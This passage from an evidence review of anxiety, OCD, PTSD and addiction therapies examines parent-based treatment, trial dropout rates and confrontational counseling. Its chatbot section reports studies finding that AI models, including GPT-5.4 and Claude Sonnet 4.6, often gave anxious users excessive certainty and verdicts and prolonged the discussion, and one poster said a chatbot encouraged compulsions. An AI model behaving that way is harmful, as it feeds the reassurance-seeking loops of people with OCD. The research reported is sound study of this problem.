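The letter to Hannah might say that her parents know how scary bedtime is and are sure she can manage it, and that from Monday her father will say goodnight and go downstairs. It tells her about the plan without asking her permission. Her distress on Monday night therefore does not fully meet the definition of productive discomfort, because her parents agreed to it on her behalf. A session rating would not measure that distress either, because her parents attend the sessions and she does not.

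In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) compared SPACE with cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for the child. They randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders, 64 to SPACE and 60 to CBT. Both treatments lasted twelve sessions. According to Hicklin's summary from the US National Institutes of Health, *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, parents in the CBT group received no treatment themselves, only information about their child's therapy.

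This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. Researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and check whether the results rule out anything larger. If the margin were 3 points on an anxiety scale and the data were compatible with SPACE being up to 2 points worse than CBT, SPACE would pass. It would fail if the data were compatible with a shortfall of 4 points, even if the groups' averages were identical. A larger margin makes the test easier to pass. Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues write in their abstract that they based their margins on statistical and clinical considerations, but they give no figures there.

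SPACE was noninferior to CBT on all anxiety measures, whether the ratings came from independent evaluators, parents or the children. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that 87.5 percent of children improved significantly with SPACE and 75.5 percent with CBT, and that about 60 percent in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder. The evaluators who made the diagnoses did not know which treatment a child had received.

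The improvement rates probably leave out children who did not finish. The CBT rate of 75.5 percent matches 37 of 49 children but no whole number out of the 60 in that group, and the SPACE rate of 87.5 percent matches 42 of 48. The 49 and 48 add up to 97, the number of children who completed all treatment sessions and assessments. With groups this small, chance could easily account for the difference in SPACE's favor.

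The researchers assigned treatments at random, and in one group the therapists worked only with the parents. The trial is therefore good evidence that changing what parents do can help an anxious child about as much as treating the child. It had no untreated group, so it does not show how many of these children would have improved without treatment.

The trial also cannot isolate the effect of accommodation. SPACE parents learned both to respond supportively and to accommodate less, and either could have helped. Accommodation fell in the CBT group too, presumably because less frightened children needed less of it. It fell further with SPACE, but SPACE was not clearly better at reducing anxiety. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* also notes that adding parent training to children's CBT has not improved short-term results. Reducing accommodation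 may therefore be one way to help children recover, but one that adds little when they are already practicing exposure.

Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues used data from the same 124 children to look for predictors of which treatment works better for which child. One of the 39 possible predictors they tested was how negatively a mother behaved while she and her child worked on hard puzzles. On parents' ratings, children with more negative mothers and higher levels of the hormone oxytocin improved more with SPACE, while children with less negative mothers improved more with CBT. Children who happened to get the treatment identified as better for them improved by 13.0 points on their parents' ratings, compared with 8.5 for the others. On the children's own ratings, the figures were 12.0 and 11.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the study tested many predictors on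 a small sample, clinicians should not choose treatments this way until someone replicates the finding.

Later studies of SPACE are encouraging but do not show what caused the improvement. Rozenblat and colleagues' pilot included the parents of only 15 autistic children. In *Tele-SPACE*, 50 mothers attended groups by video through a public clinic, and both their accommodation and their children's anxiety fell, but the study had no comparison group. Another trial randomly assigned the families of 68 young people to either the full twelve sessions or a book and four sessions, and the version they received did not predict whether the young person responded. Either the shorter version is enough, or many of these young people would have improved without treatment.

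A trial that began in November 2025 should be more informative. It compares SPACE with a parent education and support program. Syfrah lists a target of 108 participants. Parents in both groups will get a therapist's time and attention, so a better result for SPACE would be stronger evidence that its specific teaching helps.

### Declining to reassure

Therapists who withhold reassurance try to offer support instead. Reassurance addresses the threat ("you can't catch it that way"), whereas support addresses the person's ability to bear the fear. Halldórsson and Salkovskis found that patients with OCD often sought support as well as reassurance, but significantly fewer patients with health anxiety did. A client who has only ever asked for reassurance may need the therapist to show him what support sounds like.

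At his next session, Tom holds up his thumb before sitting down. "Just this once," he says. "Can it get in through a cut?" The therapist says he looks as if that question has bothered him all weekend, and asks what would happen if she told him no. "I'd feel better," he says. She asks how long that would last. "Until the parking lot." "Then I'd rather not give you relief that ends so soon," she says. "We agreed I'd leave this question open, and I know it's horrible. You also stood in that hallway for twenty minutes with your hands unwashed. Let's start, and at the end you can tell me how much the question is bothering you."

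She has acknowledged Tom's distress, reminded him of their agreement and given him a reason to think he can cope, all without saying anything about herpes. The agreement is essential because without it he would have expected an answer, and might well have taken her refusal for indifference. Tone matters too, because if she grinned and said "you know I can't tell you that", Tom would infer that the answer is no.

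Claire can use the same approach once she and Tom have agreed on it. She might say, "That sounds like the doorknob worry, and I'm not going to answer it, but come and sit with me." Tom will probably ask more insistently for a few evenings. SPACE includes extra material to prepare parents for the same reaction in children.

### When to answer the question

Some questions asked out of worry deserve a direct answer. Ruth needed her doctor to examine her and tell her that her heart was healthy before she could sensibly run up a stairwell. Tom is likewise entitled to one clear explanation of how herpes spreads. Once he has that information and nothing has changed, another answer becomes part of the reassurance loop. Wang draws a similar line, counting it as a sign of reassurance seeking when people ask again despite earlier answers, but excluding those who want new information.

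Therapists should not withhold answers or help when a client may be in danger. If Ruth fainted on the stairs or had crushing chest pain, her therapist should stop the exercise and get medical help, even if they had agreed to leave questions open. If a client asks whether her husband's threats are normal, the therapist should tell her that they are not.

It can be hard to tell an anxious habit from a reasonable suspicion. One of the messages Wang collected came from someone whose partner had said at 7:30 that he was on his way home and arrived at midnight, after a stop at his ex-girlfriend's mother's house. The writer begged to know whether it was wrong to be upset. A therapist who knew the couple might recognize this as the writer's fifth such question that week, or might think the writer had good reason to ask, but nobody can be sure from one message.

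### Chatbots as a source of reassurance

Claire goes to bed at eleven and sometimes loses her temper, which limits how often Tom can ask. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and will answer the same question twenty times. Wang argues that this could keep Tom seeking reassurance, whereas a friend would eventually point out that he had already answered.

Some people with OCD already use chatbots like this. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analyzed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. Thirty-one described compulsively using AI to ask for reassurance, confess, or have the chatbot make decisions. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that it would destroy the world, and 38 discussed AI and OCD more generally. A few posts fell into more than one group.

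Several posters had turned to a chatbot to avoid bothering their parents or friends. One thought that friends now believed the OCD had improved because the questions had stopped. If those friends filled in a questionnaire about accommodation, their scores would improve even though the poster was still seeking reassurance, now from a chatbot. One poster reported that ChatGPT had refused to keep answering, and another reported that it had encouraged compulsions.

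Barkhuff concludes that generative AI in its current form harms people with OCD, but the posts cannot establish this. They came from people who chose to write about AI on an OCD forum, and someone who asked a chatbot twice and lost interest would have had little reason to post. Barkhuff also used the posts that the site ranked as most relevant, could not verify diagnoses, and was the only person who classified the posts. A few posters said that a chatbot's reassurance got them out of a spiral. Short-term relief is part of the reassurance loop, but the chatbot may also have really helped them. The posts do show that some people recognize their chatbot use as a compulsion and want help to stop.

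Patients may also value the reassurance that clinicians try to withhold. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 2024 interviews with 24 adults who said they had OCD. They valued empathy and reassurance from clinicians highly and doubted that AI could replace them. One said it was comforting, during a flare-up, to hear from an expert that his symptoms did not mean he was insane. The researchers suggest that this emphasis may partly reflect the disorder itself. If so, patients with OCD may give higher session ratings to therapists who reassure them, as Ruth might have. However, the interview guide contained only one question about AI, and the study did not test the effects of reassurance from a chatbot.

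Wang tested how chatbots respond to reassurance seeking, using 360 messages adapted from Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the publicly downloadable models Qwen and Gemma each replied once to every message. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply showed certain behaviors, including expressing more certainty than the facts allowed.

| Model | Excessive certainty | Told the user what to think or do | Prolonged the discussion | Pointed out the reassurance pattern |
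|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 78% | 91% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 61% | 69% | 38% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 98% | 99% | 3% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 96% | 93% | 1% | 23% |

Most replies gave users the certainty they wanted, and often a verdict too. Many also contained something a therapist would approve of. In reply to someone terrified of the nerve disease ALS, GPT-5.4 wrote that reassurance relieves health anxiety only briefly before the person seeks more. It then invited the user to list their symptoms so it could help assess them.

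The percentages probably overstate the problem. In the same reply, GPT-5.4 told the user that worrying about ALS cannot cause it, and the judge marked this true statement as excessively certain. Three people checked GPT-5.4's selection of reassurance-seeking posts and mostly agreed with it, but nobody similarly checked its judgments of the replies, which included some of its own. Because each model answered only once, the test could not show what happens when a user returns an hour later seeking reassurance about a cut on his thumb.

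None of this work measured whether anyone's OCD got worse, and no controlled study of chatbot reassurance seems to have done so. Researchers could recruit people with OCD who already take their doubts to a chatbot and randomly assign them to a chatbot that always answers or one that answers once and then offers support. After two months, they could compare scores on the Yale-Brown scale. They would also have to ask whether participants had taken their questions to a different chatbot or back to their families.

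## Dropout from trauma-focused therapy

Trauma-focused therapies for PTSD work directly on the memory of a traumatic event, or on what the client has come to believe because of it. People with PTSD tend to avoid both, which makes these treatments especially hard for them, and many drop out, meaning they leave before finishing the planned or recommended course. A client who quits in week four has already gone through much of the distress of treatment and may never benefit from it.

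### What each therapy asks of a client

Marcus, a hypothetical 31-year-old veteran, swapped places with a friend in a convoy, and a roadside bomb killed the friend. Marcus now sleeps badly, avoids highways and believes the death was his fault.

In prolonged exposure, the treatment used in the Leiden studies, he would have 8 to 15 sessions (Watkins, Sprang and Rothbaum, 2018, *Treating PTSD*). His therapist would first explain common reactions to trauma and teach him a breathing exercise, which he is not meant to use during exposure. He would then recount the explosion in the present tense, talk about the feelings that came up, and practice at home with a recording of himself. He would also drive on highways until they frightened him less.

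Cognitive processing therapy usually takes twelve weekly sessions and would focus on Marcus's beliefs. Therapists call a thought like "If I hadn't swapped, he'd be alive, so I killed him" a stuck point. Marcus would learn to question such thoughts and practice every day. In the original version, he would also have written a detailed account of the explosion, but the current manual leaves this out.

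Present-centered therapy does not involve revisiting the trauma memory. Researchers first developed it as a comparison treatment for trials, according to O'Doherty, Whelan and colleagues (2023) in *Psychosocial interventions for survivors of rape and sexual assault experienced during adulthood*. It relies on what most therapies share: a supportive relationship, an explanation of the symptoms and how to relieve them, a safe place to talk about problems, and hope. Marcus might spend a session on a fight he had with his sister. The therapist could explain that PTSD makes people irritable, but she would not ask him to recall the convoy.

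### How many people leave

A 2025 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Penix-Smith and Joshua Swift examined dropout from PTSD treatment in military populations, covering 181 articles, 232 treatments and 124,092 people. HealthDay (2025) reports an overall dropout rate of 25.6 percent. The rate was 40.1 percent for weekly cognitive processing therapy and 34.7 percent for weekly prolonged exposure, compared with 16.1 percent for weekly present-centered therapy.

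Other dropout rates in the same analysis don't fit the explanation that people leave because the treatment makes them relive the trauma. Only 6.9 percent dropped out of group-based exposure, a lower rate than for present-centered therapy. Weekly cognitive processing therapy had the highest dropout rate, although its current version doesn't require clients to give a detailed account of the event.

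Earlier researchers found that a trauma focus had a much smaller effect on dropout, or none. Imel, Laska and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-analysis of Dropout in Treatments for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder*, pooled 42 studies, 17 of which compared active treatments directly. Average dropout was about 18 percent, and more attention to the trauma did not predict more dropout. In *Dropout from psychological therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults*, Lewis, Roberts and colleagues found dropout rates of 18 percent with a trauma focus and 14 percent without. They concluded that dropout was a particular problem for trauma-focused treatments, but Purnell, Graham and colleagues (2024) call the difference small in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of PTSD symptoms at mid-treatment*.

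Some of the "no difference" results are also uncertain. *The relative efficacy of bona fide psychotherapies for post-traumatic stress disorder* found no significant difference in dropout between exposure therapies and other treatments across 14 comparisons. The best estimate was 22 percent more dropout from exposure, and the data were compatible with anything from 10 percent less to 67 percent more.

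Present-centered therapy seems to be a real exception. In three fairly large trials that compared it directly with trauma-focused treatments, Imel's team found dropout of 22 percent from present-centered therapy and 36 percent from the trauma-focused treatments. They suggest that the treatments in most other comparisons were too similar in trauma focus to show an effect. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* also found a gap in seven PTSD trials that compared cognitive behavioral therapy with present-centered therapy or other "psychological placebos", which offer attention and support without the specific techniques. *Evidence-based treatment for adult women with child abuse-related Complex PTSD* reports the largest gap, but from only two trials.

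| Analysis | Trauma-focused or CBT | Comparison treatment | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penix-Smith and Swift | 35–40% | 16% (present-centered) | Pooled rates, military |
| Imel and colleagues | 36% | 22% (present-centered) | Within three trials |
| Lewis and colleagues | 18% | 14% (no trauma focus) | Pooled rates |
| *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* | 21% | 15% (psychological placebo) | Within seven trials |
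| *Evidence-based treatment for adult women with child abuse-related Complex PTSD* | 40% | 18% (no exposure) | Within two trials |

### Why the estimates disagree

Dropout rates vary between analyses partly because the participants differ. Wright, Karyotaki and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of study dropout in cognitive-behavioural therapy with a trauma focus*, obtained individual records for 823 people from 25 trials. They found that 23 percent of civilians dropped out, compared with 42 percent of soldiers and veterans. An analysis restricted to military samples will therefore produce higher dropout rates for trauma-focused therapy than one that includes mostly civilians.

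Researchers also define dropout in different ways. If Marcus attends ten of his twelve sessions and then moves away, he is a dropout if finishing means attending every session, but a completer if it means attending 80 percent. Wright's team counted people as dropouts if they missed the assessment after treatment, so Marcus's status would depend on whether he filled in the last questionnaire. Horton, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined such definitions in *Pacing in posttraumatic stress disorder therapy*. Only a third of the groups that received one of the main trauma-focused therapies came from trials that defined completion as finishing all the sessions or the whole course. For many trials, the only description was that people had "completed treatment".

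The third difference is between pooled and direct comparisons. The pooled dropout rates for present-centered therapy and cognitive processing therapy come largely from different clinics and trials. In *Dropout from PTSD treatment in military samples*, Edwards Stewart discusses her own meta-analysis and notes that dropout tended to be similarly high or low across all the treatment groups in a study. When pooled rates are compared, a feature of the studies, such as long drives to the clinic, could therefore look like an effect of the treatment. A direct comparison avoids this problem because both groups are in the same study.

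Penix-Smith and Swift's data cover an average of more than 500 people per treatment, so much of the data probably comes from clinic records rather than trials. That makes their rates more useful than trial rates for predicting dropout at a veterans' clinic, but less useful for identifying its causes. Even for a clinic, an average can be misleading. *No client left behind* (2024), a meta-analysis of all outpatient therapy for US service members and veterans, found the same 25.6 percent average, but estimated that the rate in a new study could be anywhere from about 2 percent to more than 80 percent.

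The direct comparisons are better evidence than the military averages on whether the type of therapy affects dropout. They suggest that dropout is higher in trauma-focused therapy than in present-centered therapy, probably by 6 to 14 percentage points rather than the 19 to 24 in the military averages.

### What clients gain

A treatment with more dropout could still help more people. ConsultantLive's *Up to 86% Lose PTSD Diagnosis with Trauma-Focused Psychotherapy* reports on a 2025 review of 34 randomized trials, in which Tiffany Milligan and others estimated the share of patients who no longer met the criteria for PTSD after treatment. The share was highest, at 86 percent, for eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR), in which the patient recalls the trauma while following a moving object with her eyes. It was 28 percent for present-centered therapy and 13 percent for a waiting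 list or minimal attention.

Comparing the 86 percent of patients who lost their PTSD diagnosis after EMDR with the 28 percent who did after present-centered therapy would exaggerate the advantage of trauma-focused work. The EMDR trials took place outside the United States and included no veterans, while the three trials of present-centered therapy in Purnell and colleagues' analysis all used military samples. A fairer comparison with the 28 percent is the 44 to 50 percent of veterans who lost the diagnosis after cognitive processing therapy or prolonged exposure.

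Leithner, Schreyer and colleagues (2026) list several direct comparisons in *The role of dosage and intensity in trauma-focused treatments*, a meta-analysis of 73 randomized trials. In the largest, published by Schnurr and others in 2007, 141 people had prolonged exposure and 143 had present-centered therapy. Prolonged exposure reduced symptoms slightly more (*g* = 0.24). Two smaller trials found large advantages for trauma-focused therapy, 1.07 for cognitive processing therapy and 0.92 for prolonged exposure. In a trial with 33 people, present-centered therapy did better than narrative exposure therapy, though chance could explain that result. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* reports an average advantage of only 0.14 over present-centered therapy and other psychological placebos in its seven PTSD trials.

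So trauma-focused therapy works better on average, but much of what it achieves over a waiting list, a good supportive therapist can achieve too.

### Weighing dropout against benefit

A hypothetical calculation shows how dropout and benefit combine. Its dropout rates resemble the military averages, but its response rates are invented. "Response" means an improvement large enough to matter to the client. Suppose 35 percent of clients drop out of trauma-focused therapy and 60 percent of those who finish respond. In present-centered therapy, 16 percent drop out and 45 percent of those who finish respond. In both therapies, 20 percent of dropouts respond.

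| Of every 100 clients who start | Trauma-focused | Present-centered |
|---|---|---|
| Drop out | 35 | 16 |
| Finish | 65 | 84 |
| Finish and respond | 39 | 37.8 |
| Drop out and respond | 7 | 3.2 |
| Respond in all | 46 | 41 |

In general, if *d* is the share who drop out, *c* the response rate among completers and *l* the response rate among those who leave, the overall response rate is

(1 − *d*) × *c* + *d* × *l*

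Trauma-focused therapy has the higher response rate among everyone who started, 46 percent to 41, even though more than twice as many people dropped out of it. But its lead is only 5 points, compared with 15 among completers. The gentler therapy would match it if about 51 percent of its completers responded instead of 45.

The result also depends heavily on dropout. With these response rates, trauma-focused therapy would lose its lead if 47.5 percent of clients dropped out. Dropout that high is plausible, since Horton and colleagues cite a trial under ordinary clinical conditions in which 51 percent dropped out. If nobody who left responded, the two therapies would be nearly tied, at 39 and 37.8 percent.

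Even with better numbers, the formula would have a weakness, because clients who finish differ from clients who leave, and some may finish because the treatment is already working for them. If a clinic persuaded ten more people to stay, fewer than six of them might respond. Researchers avoid part of this problem with an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to each treatment, whether or not they finished. Leithner's team used such results where trials reported them. An advantage found this way already accounts for dropout, so subtracting the effect of dropout again would count it twice. Researchers still have to estimate the scores of people who never returned for the last assessment.

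### Do clients get worse halfway through?

Therapists often worry that working on a trauma memory will make PTSD worse, at least for a time. Purnell and colleagues tested this with 23 randomized trials that measured symptoms in the middle of treatment. If trauma-focused therapy caused a lasting flare-up, its clients should have had worse symptoms at that point than people in other treatments or on a waiting list.

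Partway through treatment, symptoms were slightly lower in the trauma-focused groups than in the comparison groups, though the difference was possibly due to chance (*g* = 0.16). In the twelve highest-quality trials, it was a little larger and statistically significant. By the end of treatment, the difference had grown to *g* = 0.57. Depression was also lower in the trauma-focused groups at both points. Some clients may dread sessions even as their symptoms improve.

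The averages could hide individuals who got worse. Some treatments start working on the traumatic memory in the second or third session, so a flare-up might have passed before the mid-treatment measurement. Purnell and colleagues also warn that anyone who got worse and left early would be missing from the data. Only 77.7 percent of participants completed the mid-treatment measures.

Across the trials in the main analysis, people assigned to trauma-focused therapy were less likely to have a mid-treatment score (709 of 957, or 74 percent) than people in the comparison groups (745 of 902, or 83 percent). In one trial, 34 of 58 women assigned to cognitive processing therapy were still providing scores, compared with 59 of 71 assigned to yoga. If the extra people missing from the therapy groups left because they felt worse, those groups' average scores would look better than they should.

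Some evidence counts against that explanation. Purnell and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Foa and others in which people who dropped out of prolonged exposure were no more likely to have had a flare-up than those who stayed. They also cite an analysis of four trials in which no one in trauma-focused treatment had worse PTSD at the end than at the start, while 8.1 percent of people on waiting lists did. It is reasonable to tell Marcus that most people do not get worse, but not that nobody does.

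### Who leaves, and whether some leave well

Wright and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to drop out of trials, and Semmlinger, Takano and colleagues found the same in ordinary German outpatient clinics (*Dropout From Trauma-Focused Treatment for PTSD in a Naturalistic Setting*). In those clinics, patients who lived with their parents were less likely to drop out than those who lived alone, and the therapist's experience made no significant difference. Only 15.4 percent of the 195 patients dropped out, so routine care does not always have higher dropout than trials.

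Clients with more severe symptoms may also be more likely to drop out. In some of the trials with women abused as children, those who left had more severe PTSD, depression or dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings). In one trial, every woman with borderline personality disorder who was assigned to exposure dropped out, while none of those assigned to present-centered therapy did. This result is a reason for caution, but the trial was small and the subgroup was even smaller.

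Some people who leave therapy early have already improved. Leithner and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Galovski and others in which therapists continued cognitive processing therapy until clients were well enough to stop. Of those who reached that point, 58 percent did so before the twelfth session and 34 percent needed more than twelve. In a standard course, someone in the first group might reasonably stop after session eight and be recorded as a dropout. In Horton's review, four of the 35 prolonged exposure groups came from trials that counted people as completers if they stopped early because they had improved, but none of the 30 cognitive processing therapy groups did.

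Nobody knows how many clients who drop out have recovered by the time they leave. Session ratings can't help, because a client who doesn't come back doesn't fill one in. If Marcus completes a symptom questionnaire before each session, his therapist has his score from the last one he attended. If he stops coming, she can call him with some idea of whether he is better or avoiding her.

### Keeping people in treatment

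The most promising way to reduce dropout is to hold sessions more often. Penix-Smith and Swift found dropout of 8.5 percent for cognitive processing therapy and 5.5 percent for prolonged exposure in intensive outpatient programs. People who can clear two weeks for treatment may be unusually determined, so randomized trials are more informative. Leithner and colleagues found four randomized trials comparing intensive with standard schedules. In two, prolonged exposure over a short period raised completion from about 75 percent to 86 percent in one and 91 percent in the other. In the remaining two, the schedule made no difference to completion. Overall, patients were clearly more likely to finish intensive treatment, and symptoms improved about equally on both schedules.

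Horton and colleagues compared results across 66 studies and found that people were more likely to finish prolonged exposure when sessions took place more than once a week. They found no such effect for cognitive processing therapy. One possible explanation for the prolonged exposure result is that clients have less time between sessions to dread recounting the trauma again. If an intensive schedule cut dropout to 10 percent in the invented example, and 60 percent of completers still responded, the overall response rate would rise from 46 to 56 percent.

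However, getting people to attend does not guarantee that they will benefit. Two small trials in Leithner's list offered some patients financial incentives alongside prolonged exposure. Completion rose from 20 to 90 percent in one and from 29 to 89 percent in the other. In the first trial, symptoms improved no more with the incentives than without them. In the second, they seemed to improve more with the incentives, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, so it is hard to be sure.

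Shorter treatment is another option. In written exposure therapy, clients write about the trauma during a few sessions and have much less to do between them. Three trials on Leithner's list compared it with longer therapies. In two, cognitive processing therapy or prolonged exposure had only a slight advantage, which chance could explain. In the third, cognitive processing therapy did clearly better (*g* = 0.55). Between 56 and 64 percent of people finished the longer therapies, so written exposure therapy could keep many more clients. Shorter sessions are less promising. In the larger of two trials of prolonged exposure, 62.5 percent of clients finished with 60-minute sessions, compared with 73.8 percent with 90-minute sessions.

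Clinics could also let clients choose. Watkins and colleagues cite a study in which veterans at a specialist PTSD clinic preferred prolonged exposure to present-centered therapy, so clients do not necessarily want to avoid distressing treatment. A therapist could describe all three treatments and their dropout rates to Marcus, who could then decide how much distress he is willing to accept. If he chooses prolonged exposure, he may still find it hard to come back for the fifth session.

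## Confrontational counseling in addiction treatment

In confrontational counseling, a counselor or group accuses a client of lying to himself about his drinking or drug use and keeps up the pressure until he admits it. The distress comes from the people confronting him, whereas in exposure therapy it comes from approaching something the client fears. American addiction programs relied on confrontation for decades, and many of their staff thought the distress itself was therapeutic.

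### How confrontation became standard

*The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces confrontational counseling to theories about addicts' characters. In the 1920s, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kolb described a type of narcotics addict who took drugs for pleasure and had a defective personality. In the 1940s and 1950s, Harry Tiebout made a similar argument about alcoholics. He thought that denial and other defenses kept alcoholics from seeing themselves accurately, and that they would recover only after they "hit bottom" and surrendered. On this view, a therapist could hasten recovery by breaking through the defenses, and ordinary psychotherapy seemed too gentle to do that.

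In January 1958 Charles Dederich, less than a year sober, began hosting loud, profane discussion meetings for alcoholics in California. That September he and his followers left Alcoholics Anonymous, where members didn't criticize one another, and founded Synanon, a community run by former addicts. Its central practice was "the Game", a group session in which members attacked and ridiculed one another, sometimes for days. By the mid-1970s more than 500 American programs were modeled on Synanon.

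Some early programs of this kind made newcomers confess that they were babies who needed help. Residents who misbehaved might have to shave their heads or wear a diaper. Hazelden, an influential treatment center in Minnesota, introduced a "hot seat" in 1967. One patient sat in the middle of the group while the others judged him on a list of 23 traits, 22 of which were defects. Employers used confrontation too. In a case reported in 1983, a company's medical director told an executive at a surprise meeting to shut up and listen, saying that alcoholics are liars.

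Counselors who confronted their clients saw plenty of denial, but probably caused some of it. Most people defend themselves when someone insults them, and the counselors took this as proof of the theory that denial is characteristic of addiction. White and Miller report that researchers have found no characteristic set of defenses among people in alcohol treatment. In one group of patients, those who showed more denial were more likely to stay in treatment and did better afterwards.

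Hazelden publicly rejected the approach in 1985. In a 2001 survey of addiction treatment staff, however, 46 percent still wanted more confrontation.

### What trials of confrontation found

White and Miller found no convincing evidence in four decades of research that confrontational counseling is beneficial. In a Canadian trial, researchers randomly assigned 100 offenders with drug or alcohol problems to eight weeks of confrontational groups or to the institution's usual program. The groups made no difference overall, but offenders with low self-esteem were more likely to reoffend after attending them. In another trial, the dropout rate was four times as high in a confrontational group as in behavioral group therapy. In a third, patients watched film of themselves drunk. Fifty-six percent dropped out, compared with 10 percent of the control group, and those who stayed did no better.

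In a trial of whether shame deters drunk drivers, judges randomly assigned some offenders to attend a panel where people harmed by drunk drivers told their stories. Those who attended left feeling ashamed, humiliated and guilty. First offenders who attended were as likely to reoffend as those who did not, but repeat offenders who attended were significantly more likely to reoffend. If the organizers had asked attendees to rate the panel as they left, low ratings would have been a useful warning, whereas Ruth's low rating after the stairwell would have been misleading.

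Programs also taught that relatives who made excuses for an alcoholic were "enabling" his drinking, an idea close to accommodation. In 1973 Vernon Johnson, a clergyman, proposed that families confront the drinker in a surprise meeting. A later trial randomly assigned 130 relatives and friends to prepare for such a meeting, to get help through Al-Anon (a support group for families), or to learn a behavioral approach. The first two groups did not differ significantly, and 21 percent of the drinkers in those groups combined entered treatment, compared with 64 percent in the behavioral group. Seventy percent of those preparing for a confrontation never held the meeting, which may explain why earlier reports on completed meetings were so favorable.

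Many of these studies were small enough to miss a real effect. White and Miller did not pool the results statistically, and Miller helped develop the main alternative to confrontation. They also describe a Romanian trial in which patients relapsed less after watching film of their own delirium tremens, a dangerous state of confusion during alcohol withdrawal. But the therapist explained the symptoms to each patient privately instead of berating him, and also collected the follow-up data. Even so, a method that worked well should have produced a clear success in at least one of so many trials.

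### The 1993 comparison of two styles

The best-known trial, *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993), was small. It randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers, 18 women and 24 men, to three groups. Two groups received an immediate two-session checkup on their drinking, one in a directive-confrontational style and the other in a client-centered style, in which the counselor listens and tries to understand the client's view. The third group had to wait for the checkup. The same counselors used both styles, and the researchers coded audiotapes of the sessions to confirm that the styles differed in practice.

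Overall, drinking fell by 57 percent within six weeks and was still down a year later. The trial examined several links but used random assignment to test only some of them.

| Link | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate checkup and drinking | Random assignment | Less drinking than in the waiting group |
| Confrontational style and client resistance | Random assignment | More resistance than with the client-centered style |
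| Confrontational style and drinking | Random assignment | No significant difference between styles |
| Client resistance and drinking a year later | Correlation | More resistance went with poorer outcomes |
| Counselor's confrontations and drinking a year later | Correlation | More confrontation went with more drinking (*r* = 0.65) |

The trial is good evidence that confrontation provokes resistance, but it does not establish that confrontation makes people drink more. White and Miller report that drinking fell by 69 percent with the client-centered style and 41 percent with the confrontational one, a large gap that could still be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, this comparison included only 28 people.

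Later writers often cite the correlation of 0.65. It would account for 42 percent of the variance in drinking, far more than almost anything else a counselor does. But if it comes from 28 clients, it is compatible with a true value from about 0.37 to 0.82. Confrontation was also the only counselor behavior that predicted drinking, and the strongest of several correlations in a small sample tends to be an overestimate.

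The direction of causation is also uncertain. A client who dismisses every concern tempts a counselor to argue, and that client might have kept drinking whatever the counselor did. Randomly assigning clients to a counseling style does not solve this problem, because counselors using the same style could still confront some clients more than others.

### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a style of counseling in which the client, rather than the counselor, makes the case for change. According to *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller first wrote it down as guidelines for drawing out clients' own reasons to change and responding with empathy to their reasons not to. It assumes that most clients are ambivalent, so if the counselor argues for one side, the client is likely to defend the other. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely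 Unknown* describes its central hypothesis, which is that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

Frank, an invented client, is 46 and drinks seven or eight beers a night. He tells his counselor that he came only because his wife, Linda, kept pressing him to, and that he has never missed a day of work.

A confrontational counselor replies, "You've been lucky. You're an alcoholic, and that story about work is how you hide it." Frank says his father was an alcoholic and he is nothing like him. "That's exactly what an alcoholic would say," the counselor answers. Frank points out that he didn't drink during Lent. He has now given three reasons why he doesn't have a problem, and he believes each a little more than he did at the start of the session.

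In the other style, the counselor says, "You've kept your job, and you're proud of that. What worries Linda?" Frank says she thinks he is no use after eight o'clock. "No use how?" He looks at the floor and says that in March their daughter had a fever of 104 and he couldn't drive her to the hospital, so Linda had to wake a neighbor. "You'd have wanted to be the one who took her," says the counselor. "Of course I would," Frank says. "I'm her dad. I can't keep doing that."

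The counselor has not told Frank to drink less. Frank's last sentence is what researchers call change talk, a statement in favor of changing. His remark about Lent was sustain talk, a statement in favor of carrying on as before.

Frank may well go home from the second conversation feeling worse than if he had spent the hour arguing, because nothing the first counselor said was as painful as the night in March. White and Miller report that counselors watching demonstrations of motivational interviewing sometimes remarked that it was actually very confrontational. They suggest that confrontation is a goal, to help a client face his situation, and that counselors should choose the style that best achieves it.

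### Does motivational interviewing reduce drinking and drug use?

Motivational interviewing helps, but it has little advantage over other treatments. Cochrane's 2023 review, *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs*, pooled 93 randomized trials with 22,776 participants. The table gives effect sizes on the same scale as Cohen's *d*, where a positive number means less drinking or drug use with motivational interviewing.

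| Compared with | Right after treatment | Short-term | Medium-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The benefit over no treatment is moderate at first but soon shrinks. None of the differences from other active treatments, which were often educational programs, was statistically significant. Cochrane rated the certainty of most of this evidence as low or very low, and 69 of the trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

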